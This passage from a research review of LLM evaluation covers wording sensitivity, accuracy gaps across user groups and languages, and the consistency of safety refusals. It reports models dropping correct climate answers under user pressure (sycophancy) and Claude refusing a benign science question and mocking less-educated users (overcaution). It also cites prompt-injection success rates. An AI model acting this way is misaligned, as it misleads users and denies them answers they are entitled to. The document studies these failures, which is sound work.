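Romanou and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about rankings. A single perturbation changed the order of their six open models in 63% of cases. This strict measure counts even one swap between neighboring models, which would lower the rank correlation only to 0.94. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation left correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, so the order mostly held. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks led to lower correlations, between 0.63 and 0.67. Rankings were more stable when the prompt also included worked examples.

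The disagreement between these studies comes partly from the models they compare. The 34 models in the first study had average scores from 24% to 87%, and a loss of a few points can't reverse the order of two models that are 30 points apart. But a tau of 0.9 would still mean that about 28 of the 561 pairs had reversed. Reversals are most likely between models with similar scores, which are usually the ones people want to compare when choosing a model. On SQuAD, substituting synonyms moved GPT-4.1 Nano from 8th place to 12th, and changing the syntax moved GPT-OSS-120B from 14th to 9th. Rewording will usually preserve a ten-point lead on a benchmark but may reverse a one-point lead.

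### Factual questions and questions about beliefs

Researchers also give language models political and social surveys and interpret the answers as the models' values. These questions have no answer key, so evaluators can only check whether the model's answer stays the same. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared three sets of factual questions with three surveys. They tested Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models at temperature zero but did not report the versions.

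The consistency score is the share of a question's variants that received the model's most common answer to that question. It averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for survey items.

| Change to the prompt | Factual | Survey | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
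| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |

Replacing words with synonyms affected factual and survey questions almost equally. Survey answers were less stable than factual answers mainly when the researchers changed how the prompt presented the options. When a model doesn't strongly favor any option, the options' position or layout may determine its answer, and a model is more likely to favor one option when the question is factual.

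The option-order figures need some caution. If a model keeps choosing "agree" while "agree" moves from A to C, an evaluator has to convert the letters back to the answers they stand for, or the model will seem to have changed its answer. Kamal and colleagues describe this step clearly for substituted labels but not for reordered options. Without the option-order results, the averages are 0.91 for factual questions and 0.86 for surveys, so both look much steadier, though a gap remains. The score also treats a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" the same as a move from "agree" to "disagree", which makes survey answers look less stable than the opinions they express.

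### Models from the second half of 2026

The studies so far tested models that newer ones have since replaced. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, nearly all from the second half of 2026, on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam above them. The questions form 136 families of four, each made up of an original and three edited versions. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these results to calculate the chance that a model would answer a question correctly four times out of four, and the chance that it would do so for all four questions in a family, giving 16 correct answers.

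| Model | One answer right | All 4 answers to a question right | All 16 answers in a family right | All 16 right, low reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 74.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 63.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 89.2% | 67.6% | 35.3% |

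Except in the last column, the models used the highest reasoning effort tested. GPT-6.2 Astra's first two figures are almost equal, so it got nearly every question either always right or always wrong, and chance had little to do with its failures. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the 16-answer score came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got right in only some runs.

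Failing one version was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. If results on the four versions were independent, Gemini 4 Carbon's 93.8% accuracy would mean getting all four right in 0.938⁴, or 77%, of families. The actual figure was 80.5%. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one failed version. A user who saw such a model answer one version correctly would have good reason to expect it to get the next one right, but couldn't be certain that it would.

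However, this test measures more than the effect of wording. An edited version keeps the same kind of task but may have a different correct answer, and 58% of the questions include an image, which an edit can make harder to read. The researchers also kept only questions and versions that at least one trial model failed, so the failure rates are higher than everyday questions would produce. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, but the models gave only 11 wrong answers on the other three versions combined. This suggests that the version most models failed was harder. The models did better on text-only questions, where the top nine got all 16 answers right in 83% to 97% of families.

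Smaller models released in 2026 still lose accuracy on specialized tasks after ordinary rephrasing. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) tested small models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families on turning network operators' requests into measurable service targets, using 716 requests and 2,148 rephrased versions. Rephrasing lowered scores on valid requests in 14 of 16 combinations of model and prompt, by up to 9.4 points. The effect was larger on invalid requests, which the models should reject. Rejection rates fell in 15 of the 16 combinations, by up to 18.8 points, so a model could reject an impossible request in its short form but accept a longer version.

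### Larger models and more reasoning

Larger models are often more stable, but not on every task. In Faghih and colleagues' results for GSM8K, the majority mark differed from the original mark on 17.7% of questions for the smallest Qwen 3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and 4.1% for the largest (32 billion). On SimpleQA, the share rose from 9.1% for the smallest model to 15.0% for the largest. The smallest model got no SimpleQA question right in its original wording, so it had almost no right answers that rewording could turn wrong.

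Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost more points on MMLU when words were replaced with synonyms, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss, but lost fewer points on SQuAD and AMEGA. The larger models started with higher MMLU scores, so the correlation doesn't show that they are more fragile. Gemma 3 270M scored 13.3% in the original wording, which is worse than guessing, so its score had little room to fall. Llama 3.2 3B lost 7.0 of its 58.0 points (12%), and GPT-OSS-120B lost 9.7 of its 86.1 (11%).

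Reasoning before answering raises accuracy more reliably than it removes sensitivity to wording. Romanou and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 questions with typos, deleted function words or extra spaces, and compared its direct answers with chain-of-thought answers, where it wrote out its steps first. Chain of thought corrected 2.4 times as many answers as it made wrong, but the average accuracy loss from the edits fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The edits also made the written reasoning worse, according to a model grader. This test covered one model and only these edits, so it doesn't show how much chain of thought helps with paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues tested paraphrases on Qwen 3 models and found that long reasoning improved both accuracy and stability, but many answers still changed with the wording.

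The late-2026 models differ widely in how much they gain from reasoning. High effort roughly doubled Claude Sonnet 5.5's score for getting all 16 answers in a family right, but added only 2.5 points to GPT-6 Astra's. The gain depends as much on the kind of task as on the model. Kelly and colleagues found that moving from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks. On visual tasks, where a model that misreads the picture goes on to reason from the wrong facts, the score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

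### Voting, rewording and clearer prompts

If a model answers most wordings of a question correctly, a majority vote across several wordings could correct its errors on the rest. In Faghih and colleagues' results on GSM8K, majority-vote accuracy was 2 to 5 points higher than mean accuracy across wordings for every model, so voting would help a user whose own wording is no better than average. But across 13 models and four benchmarks, the vote was more accurate than the original wording in only 8 of 52 model-benchmark pairs. Part of the gain over the mean therefore comes from recovering accuracy lost through paraphrasing, including through faulty paraphrases. Voting also requires the model to answer every wording, which meant about nine answers per question on GSM8K.

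Faghih and colleagues also tried self-paraphrasing, which takes less computation. The model writes several versions of the question, then gives one answer with all of them in view, without a vote. They tested it on part of SimpleQA, where responses are graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last two columns, calculated from their figures, show accuracy on the questions the model attempted.

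| Model | Right | Wrong | Right among attempts, before | Right among attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 19% | 15% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 44% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 45% | 49% |

With self-paraphrasing, six of the seven models tested gave more right answers, which the researchers describe as recovering knowledge that the original wording did not bring out. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen 3 8B mainly attempted far more questions and got most of the extra ones wrong. GPT-4.1 made a small real gain. GPT-4o, the one model that gave fewer right answers, attempted fewer questions and was right more often on those it attempted. Someone who prefers no answer to a wrong one would use self-paraphrasing with GPT-4o but not with GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the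 count of right answers suggests the opposite.

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, the researchers had mostly older models reason through each question five times and took each model's most common answer. This voting usually raised accuracy by less than 3%, and agreement across paraphrases fell by about 7%.

Another approach is to make the prompt more specific. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite requests to include technical terms and explicit instructions, such as "Validate function parameters" in place of "Check the inputs". On programming tasks, this reduced the variation in scores between versions of a request by 40.7% without lowering the average score. The result is plausible because a vague request leaves the model more to decide. But the rewriting also adds information, so the method works partly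 by making the request less ambiguous rather than by making the model less sensitive to wording. A model also assigned the scores, and its own sensitivity to wording may account for some of the variation. In the network study, adding worked examples to the prompt also reduced the losses, though Qwen3.5 and the larger of the two Gemma models still rejected 4 to 11 points fewer invalid requests after rephrasing.

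### Training on many wordings

Developers can also train a model on several wordings of each task. Earlier comparisons of robustness methods, including *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025), focused on small formatting changes. Sadrieh and Štefánik used larger differences in wording and structure in *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026). They trained four Llama and Qwen models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by how closely the words matched the reference answer.

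Training on many templates helped the smallest models most. Compared with training on one template per dataset, the best schedule raised the score on the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen 3 0.6B. For Llama 3.1 8B, several of the methods slightly lowered the score on the worst template. With every method tested, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of performance. The models were small and had received no earlier instruction training, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about commercial systems.

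The order of the training examples mattered. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, after each batch of examples. When a batch contained several wordings of the same example, the wordings pushed 57% to 64% of the parameters in conflicting directions, so the adjustments partly canceled. Using a single template in each batch avoided the conflict and gave the most dependable gains on the worst template.

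Sadrieh and Štefánik also tested two methods that reward consistency. One penalizes a model when its output probabilities differ between wordings, and the other trains it to represent equivalent prompts similarly. Both usually did no better than mixing templates. On the Llama models, the first method made the probabilities more alike for tasks seen in training, but the advantage disappeared on new tasks. The second made the model's internal representations of equivalent prompts more similar when the correct answer was attached, but much less so when the model was given only the prompt, as it is when a user asks a question.

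Sadrieh's thesis is more encouraging, because it found that training can reduce how much scores vary between wordings. It attributes 54% of the variation in scores for individual examples to the combination of a particular wording with a particular example, rather than to wordings that do badly on every example. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' failure to find a fixed set of bad prompts, and it explains why choosing one good template can't solve the problem. Sadrieh therefore adapted methods for combining separately trained models, so that when wordings push a parameter in opposite directions, training follows the majority direction and ignores the rest. In the two smallest models, where training could change all the parameters, this nearly halved the variation between wordings of the same example, with little loss of accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter models used a method that needs less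 compute and trains only a small set of added parameters.

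## Whether answers hold across different users

Benchmarks usually average over all users, which can hide a group the model serves badly. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time for 95% of its users and 80% of the time for the other 5%. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 80%, or 97.1%. That is less than one percentage point below the larger group's accuracy, but people in the smaller group get wrong answers ten times as often.

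To find this gap, evaluators have to measure subgroup accuracy, the share of correct answers within each group. A random sample of users works poorly for this. If 1,000 users each asked one question, about 50 would belong to the smaller group, and the margin of error on the group's 80% accuracy would be about 11 points either way. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 680 people from that group, or nearly 14,000 users drawn at random. Researchers therefore build the groups deliberately by editing prompts so that they seem to come from a different kind of person, putting the same questions in several languages, or recruiting people.

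### Equal accuracy and identical answers

A model can be equally accurate for two groups of users and still give them different answers, because differences in opposite directions cancel out, as they do between wordings. If a model gets ten of 100 questions right only for group A and ten others right only for group B, its accuracy is the same for both groups, even though the correctness of its answer depends on the user's group for 20 of the 100 questions.

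The same answer can also be more accurate for some users than for others. A model that recommends ibuprofen to everyone with a headache is consistent, but the advice is wrong for someone who is eight months pregnant. A user's age, other medicines and country can all change which advice is right.

Evaluators therefore have to decide beforehand which facts about a user should affect the answer. A user's education doesn't change which reaction powers a nuclear plant, though it may be a good reason to explain the reaction more simply. Evaluators can allow for this by grading an answer's content separately from its style. The decision is harder in medicine, because sex and age affect how likely many illnesses are. *Compared to What?* notes that a sensitivity test can show that a patient's gender affects a model's answers, but not whether it should.

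### Changing who appears to be asking

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed a short autobiography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. One described a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate. Another described Alexei, who came from a small Russian village, had little schooling and wrote in nonstandard English. The questions and their correct answers stayed the same across bios. The questions came from TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The study tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B, which newer models have long since replaced.

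One experiment varied only education and country. The two bios for each country had the same hobbies and interests and used very similar language. The table shows accuracy on SciQ.

| User described in the bio | Claude Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bio | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
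| American, less educated | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

Claude's large loss of accuracy came from the combination of less education and being Iranian. Less education lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points for the American user, and being Iranian made almost no difference for the highly educated user. If the two effects added up, Claude would have answered about 92% of questions correctly for the less educated Iranian, but it answered only 69.3% correctly. An evaluator who varied education only among Americans, and country only among the highly educated, would have missed nearly all of this loss.

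Llama's results are harder to interpret. It lost 21 points with the bio of the highly educated American, more than with the bio of the less educated one. But in a separate experiment, which used bios adapted from the web pages of real doctoral students, it scored 89.1% and 90.2% for highly educated Americans, slightly better than with no bio. Because scores differed by more than 20 points for the same stated traits, something else in the text must have mattered, and these figures can't support a claim about how education or nationality affects Llama.

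Claude's loss is more convincing, because Claude scored above 90% with the other three bios and also did badly, at about 80%, with a second pair of bios for less educated Iranians. GPT-4 showed no significant change in this experiment, but it lost 2 to 3 points on SciQ with the second set of bios for less educated people.

Claude also refused more often. It declined to answer 10.9% of the questions that came with the bio of a less educated foreign user, compared with 3.6% with no bio and 3.0% for less educated Americans. When Alexei asked what type of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat, Claude replied that it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives and suggested talking about fishing. It answered "nuclear" when the same question came without a bio. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's replies to less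 educated users, and in less than 1% of its replies to highly educated ones.

Some of the replies printed in the paper suggest another explanation. In one, Claude wrote that people "in my village" do not worry about investing, and in another it described its own lack of schooling in a rural American accent. The prompt contained only a first-person bio, the question and an instruction to choose an option, so Claude may sometimes have taken the bio as a character to play. A model playing a man with little schooling might answer science questions incorrectly as part of the role. The user would still get a bad answer, but this is a different fault from giving worse answers to people who seem less educated. It would probably be less common in a product that labels stored facts about the user as information about the user.

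Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training is partly to blame, since human raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, but they did not test this explanation. They also acknowledge that few people introduce themselves in this way, and that the model-written bios they used exaggerate stereotypes. They tested such introductions anyway because chatbots had begun to store details about users and carry them into later conversations.

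### Medical cases in another voice

A bio is extra text, whereas the identity of a patient usually comes through in the description of the problem itself. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, edited that description. They took 100 cases, half of them model-written summaries of cancer patients with a question from the patient and half of them health questions from the website Reddit. A language model then made four new versions of each:

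- one with the patient's gender swapped
- one with all signs of gender removed
- one with hedges such as "maybe" and "I think"
- one with exclamations and words such as "really"

They left out conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, along with any case that mentioned pregnancy or menstruation, so that gender should not affect the right decision.

Four models answered three yes-or-no questions about every version: whether the patient could manage at home, whether the patient should come in, and whether the case called for a test, a referral or some other medical resource. The researchers put the same questions to 36 medical students. Three students read each version, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The models were far more cautious than the students. They almost always asked for tests or referrals and almost never recommended managing at home, which the students recommended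 about 37% more often.

Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that gender and style affect models more than they affect people. They base this on mutual information, which measures how much the answer to the original reveals about the answer to the edited version:

MI = Σ P(a, b) × log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Here a is the answer to the original version, b is the answer to the edited version, and the sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. The students scored higher than the models on nearly every comparison.

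This measure has a serious weakness when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose a model recommends home care in 2 of 100 cases and gives exactly the same answers after the edit. It is perfectly stable, but its mutual information is only 0.10 (with natural logarithms) because its answers vary so little. Suppose a student recommends home care in 50 of 100 cases and changes 20 answers after the edit, ten in each direction. The student's mutual information is 0.19, almost twice as high. Since the models gave almost the same answer to every case on two of the three questions, the students' higher scores may largely reflect the greater variety of their answers. Unanimous agreement on a case was also about 14% less common among students than among models.

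The hedged versions raise a separate problem because they slightly change what the patient reports. A patient who says they "maybe" have chest pain sounds less certain of the symptom than one who says they have it, so a different recommendation may be reasonable.

### Comparing the edit with a paraphrase

Even when an edit changes a model's answers, the trait may not be the cause. Changing a patient's gender in a text also changes some of its words, and models react to changed words. *Compared to What?* tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 case descriptions from a medical exam. Swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence and leaving the gender alone changed it in 14.1%, about seven fewer cases, so the first figure on its own would be misleading as evidence of bias.

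To separate the two effects, they compare every edit with a paraphrase of similar size:

1. Make the edit, such as swapping the gender, and count the share of tokens that changed.
2. Have a language model paraphrase the original so that nearly the same share of tokens changes. They aim to come within half a percentage point and allow 50 attempts.
3. Give the tested model the original, the edited version and the paraphrase, and record the probability of each possible answer.
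4. For each case, measure how far the edit moved those probabilities and how far the paraphrase moved them, then subtract the second distance from the first.
5. Test whether the average difference is further above zero than chance would explain.

A paraphrase used as a baseline for an edit to the user's details has to change about as much text as the edit does, because larger paraphrases change more answers. Llama 3.1 8B changed its home-care recommendation in 6% of cases when the paraphrase changed 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it changed 60%. A one-word gender swap would look harmless compared with a paraphrase that changes many words, and a heavy rewrite would look biased compared with one that changes very few.

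One measure of distance for step 4 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares two sets of probabilities, P and Q, with the average of the two, M:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The result is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Suppose a model gives "come to the clinic" a probability of 90% for the original, 80% after the gender swap and 85% after the paraphrase. The divergence from the original is about 0.014 for the gender swap and 0.004 for the paraphrase, so this case adds 0.010 to the evidence that gender matters. A flip rate would count no change here, because the answer is "come to the clinic" all three times.

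The researchers applied the test to the MedPerturb cases with two Llama models. Four edits, three questions, five measures and two models gave 120 tests. Only five were significant at a threshold corrected for multiple testing. All five involved the expressive language edit on the smaller model, and they covered two of the three questions. The test could not distinguish the effect of swapping or removing the patient's gender from the effect of paraphrasing.

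In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the output more than rerunning the same prompt did. In 12 of those 14, as far as the test could tell, the edit changed it no more than a paraphrase did, so most of these reactions were to different wording in general. A baseline of repeated runs alone would not have shown this.

This weakens the claim that gender and style have a special influence on models, at least for the two Llama models. The new analysis did not cover GPT-4 or the medical model Palmyra-Med, which were also in the original study. The students did not see paraphrased cases, so people may still be more consistent than models when the wording changes.

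The test can detect a large effect when one exists. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the patient's gender changed the answer in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more than paraphrasing did.

It also found a small bias that barely showed up in the flip rate. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But the probabilities shifted in a consistent direction, and a swap to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. A shift of that size would lower a 50% probability of "professor" to about 38%. For most biographies, the probability was far from 50%, so the shift rarely changed the answer. It would matter more for people with ambiguous biographies,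 or in software that ranks candidates by score.

### Why "no more than a paraphrase" can still mean harm

A non-significant result does not show that two effects are equal. For the 919 exam cases, treating the two flip rates as independent gives a range of roughly −2 to +4 percentage points for the extra effect of gender. Four points would be about 37 extra changed answers. The MedPerturb comparison used only 100 cases, so it could have missed even larger effects. *Compared to What?* also warns that some of its paraphrases may have changed the meaning, which would make the baseline too high and a real effect harder to detect.

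Flip rates also don't measure the direction of a change. Suppose a paraphrase changes 140 of 1,000 treatment decisions, adding treatment for 70 patients and removing it for the other 70, while changing "man" to "woman" also changes 140 decisions but removes treatment every time. Both flip rates are 14%, but only the second change leaves women worse off as a group. Divergences also measure only the size of a change. When evaluators have reason to suspect a change in a particular direction, as with the professors and nurses, they should test for it.

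Paraphrasing a prompt can itself change a model's answers a great deal. The researchers repeated a published test of demographic bias in important decisions about people, which compares 14 pairs of user profiles across 70 scenarios. On the larger Llama model, race moved the log-odds of a favorable decision by up to 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. None of the 14 effects was significantly larger than that of a paraphrase. This is evidence against attributing the changes to race in particular, but it also means that rewording an application could affect the decision as much as the applicant's race.

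Sensitivity to wording can also lead to unequal treatment when groups tend to write differently. Evaluators assign paraphrases without regard to who is asking, but in real use, wording varies with the user. If second-language speakers often use a phrasing that the model handles badly, they will get worse answers even if the model never reacts to any sign of their identity. To detect this, evaluators need text written by members of the group, because changing a name or pronoun leaves the rest of the message the same.

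### Dialects and languages

The bios that Poole-Dayan and colleagues used were partly in dialect, but the questions after them were always in standard English. Real users would write the whole message in the same dialect. To test this properly, evaluators need matched versions of each question, one in each dialect, with the same correct answer.

Using a program to convert questions between dialects is risky because dialects differ in grammar as well as vocabulary. In African American English, "he be coughing" means that he coughs regularly, while "he is coughing" in standard English can describe a single moment. A program that treats the first as a casual spelling of the second changes a medical fact. A sounder method is to have speakers of both varieties write the questions and other speakers confirm that the versions mean the same thing. Evaluators should also paraphrase the standard version,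 to separate the effect of dialect from the effect of any rewording.

Comparisons between languages work the same way, except that the questions are translated instead of reworded. For *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report presented in November 2026, UNESCO and University College London tested up to 33 leading models on climate science in 13 languages. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) gives the average accuracy for several of those languages.

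| Language | Accuracy | Wrong answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.6% | 11.4 |
| Hindi and Bengali | 83.6% | 16.4 |
| Urdu | 81.4% | 18.6 |
| Swahili | 78.3% | 21.7 |

Results in Spanish, French and Portuguese were close to those in English, but someone asking in Swahili could expect almost twice as many wrong answers as someone asking in English. For this comparison, the researchers tested only five of the 33 models in all 13 languages, according to InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study.

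A gap like this can come from the model, the translation or both. A translator may choose an unusual word for a technical term, drop a condition, or make two answer options mean nearly the same thing. If translation had made 5% of the Swahili questions unanswerable, and the models had otherwise done as well as in English, accuracy would still have been about 4 points lower than in English, which is a large part of the 10-point gap.

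Several checks can separate these causes. If most models fail the same few questions in Swahili but pass them in English, the translations of those questions may be faulty. Bilingual climate scientists can answer both versions without seeing the answer key to reveal any question whose answer changed in translation. Evaluators can also ask each model to translate the question into English before answering. If accuracy recovers, the model had the knowledge and the translated question was usable, so the loss came from how the model handles Swahili.

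Even good translations would not measure the whole problem. A professional translator usually writes complete, standard sentences, whereas a farmer asking about rain may mix Swahili with English, use local words or make spelling mistakes. Matched questions also have to make sense in every language, so they tend to leave out what speakers of one language most need to know, such as when to plant in a particular district. Accuracy on shared textbook questions may therefore overstate how well a model serves these speakers.

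### When a user disagrees

Users also differ in whether they accept an answer or dispute it. In the climate study, the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting invented evidence. Global Issues reports that every model changed some of its correct answers, and that some models ended up agreeing with plainly untrue statements, such as that carbon dioxide plays only a minor part in warming the planet. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy.

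InternetUA reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under pressure. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. If both figures describe the same answers, simple disagreement led the models to abandon roughly 25 to 28 correct answers per 100 questions. That loss is much larger than the gap between English and Swahili.

The order of the challenges limits what the test shows about expertise. The user claimed to be an expert only after an earlier objection, so that claim tested only the correct answers the model hadn't already abandoned. To find out whether "I'm a climate scientist" is more persuasive than "I don't think that's right", evaluators would need to start a new conversation for each challenge, using the same questions. They would also need a neutral follow-up, such as asking the model to check its answer, because some answers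 will change whatever the user says next.

A fair test should also include answers that were wrong to begin with. A model that never changes its answers would score perfectly when the user is mistaken, but it would also keep its wrong answers when users point out real errors. If a model changes 30% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones when users object, users can't learn which answers to trust by objecting. Evaluators should look for a model that corrects many of its wrong answers, gives up few of its right ones, and responds more to the evidence in an objection than to its tone.

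An objection, unlike a paraphrase, adds information, and sometimes that information should change the answer. For example, a doctor who mentions a test result gives the model a new fact. But the causes of climate change don't depend on the user's job title, so merely claiming expertise should make almost no difference to answers on such questions. Users who hold a false belief and say so are the most likely to get a wrong answer instead of a correct one, and they have the most to gain from hearing that the belief is false.

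### What people do with the answers

All of these tests score what the model writes, but a person also has to decide what to ask, read the reply and act on it, and any of those steps can go wrong. Bean and colleagues studied members of the public who used chatbots to make medical decisions, and found that a model's score when tested alone did not predict how well its users did.

The table uses invented numbers to show how this can happen. Both groups use the same model, which treats them identically. In this simplified example, users make the right decision only when they get a right answer and follow it.

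| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who mention the key symptoms | 70% | 50% |
| Model right when it has the key symptoms | 95% | 95% |
| Model right when it doesn't | 50% | 50% |
| Users who follow a right answer | 80% | 60% |
| Users who make the right decision | 65% | 44% |

For group A, the model is right in 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50%, or 81.5%, of conversations, and 80% of those users follow it. On a benchmark that gives it a complete description of each case, the model would score 95% for everyone. That score wouldn't show the 30-point loss for group A or the 21-point gap between the groups. Improving the model's medical knowledge would help little here. Having the model ask about the missing symptoms and explain its advice clearly would help more.

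Testing people is slow and expensive, so some evaluators have a second language model play the user. In another part of their study, Gourabathina and colleagues had GPT-4 play both a doctor and a patient. The simulated patient received the whole written case, was told to answer each question in one sentence, and could not add anything that the case didn't contain. It therefore had every relevant fact available throughout the conversation, whereas real patients may not realize that a symptom matters, may give up after two questions, or may describe a pain in a way that no case summary would.

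Simulated users can also be caricatures, as the model-written bios in the earlier test were. If an evaluator asks a model to write like a person with little schooling, the result may reflect the model's assumptions about such people more than how they actually write.

The same study gives direct evidence that models are poor stand-ins for human readers. The researchers showed the medical students some cases in their original form, some as the simulated conversation, and some as GPT-4's summary of what the simulated patient had said. With the summaries, students recommended managing at home over 30% more often and asked for tests or referrals about 20% less often. The models' recommendations hardly changed on average, so an evaluator who had used models in place of the students would have concluded that the format made little difference.

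The reason for the students' shift is uncertain. The conversations and summaries may have left out or played down important symptoms. If so, the students responded sensibly to what they read. The researchers also suggest that models may be better than people at interpreting text that models wrote. Students early in their training may react differently from experienced doctors. In any of these cases, a hospital using such summaries would need to know how its own doctors respond to them.

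Even a correct answer that is identical for everyone can affect people differently. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had American adults use ChatGPT to check claims about the climate. How credible they found the replies depended mainly on who they were. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus, paid attention to climate change, were familiar with ChatGPT or were younger tended to find the replies more credible. Wang measured credibility, so the result doesn't show who ended up better informed. To learn that, evaluators can randomly assign people to work with or without a chatbot, then compare how much it improves decisions in each group of users. They need the people without a chatbot because some groups would have done better than others anyway.

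## Consistency of refusals and other safety behavior

A single safety failure, such as giving a stranger detailed help with fraud, can do serious harm, whereas an occasional wrong answer on a test of factual knowledge only slightly lowers the average. Yet many safety benchmarks send each request once and report the share of acceptable responses, which measures the model's typical behavior. After release, people send the same kinds of request many times, so a rare bad response can matter more than the typical one.

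### How small failure rates add up

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of responding badly to each request. The chance that it handles 100 independent requests without a bad response is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one bad response is about 63%. Over 1,000 requests, that chance rises to more than 99.99%. An evaluator who sent 100 requests once each would see a perfect score in about 37% of tests, even though the model would give about 10,000 bad responses per million requests.

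The chance of failure usually differs between requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the general formula, in which p₁ is the chance of a bad response to the first request, and so on:

P(at least one bad response in n requests) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Researchers have found that many requests have a small chance of producing a bad response, even some that a model nearly always refuses. A test set of a few thousand requests can easily miss these failures.

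Repeated runs also show how failures are distributed across requests. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of failing on any request, while model B always fails on one request in 100 and never on the others. With one run per request, both fail 1% of the time on average. If someone sends the same request 100 times, model A has a 63% chance of failing at least once, while model B fails only if the request is the one in 100 it always fails on. Developers could find and correct model B's problem fairly easily once they had tested that request.

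Jones and colleagues used the spread of these probabilities to predict failures not yet seen. They estimated each test request's chance of failure, took the ten highest, and extended the trend to a larger number of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that the test requests and the later ones come from the same population.

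Current models can have much lower failure rates, but failures still add up over repeated attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains instructions meant to redirect the model. The share of attempts that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed would have fallen from 98% to 19%.

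### The same harmful request, twenty times

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, first released December 2025, revised October 2026) measured how often a model's decision changes when the request stays the same. Larsen took 876 plainly stated harmful requests from two public collections. Four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled the 70,080 responses as refusals, partial help or full compliance.

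For each request, Larsen calculated a Safety Stability Index:

SSI = responses with the most common label / all responses

One request for copyrighted material got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8. In the table, a request counts as "mixed" if its responses received more than one label.

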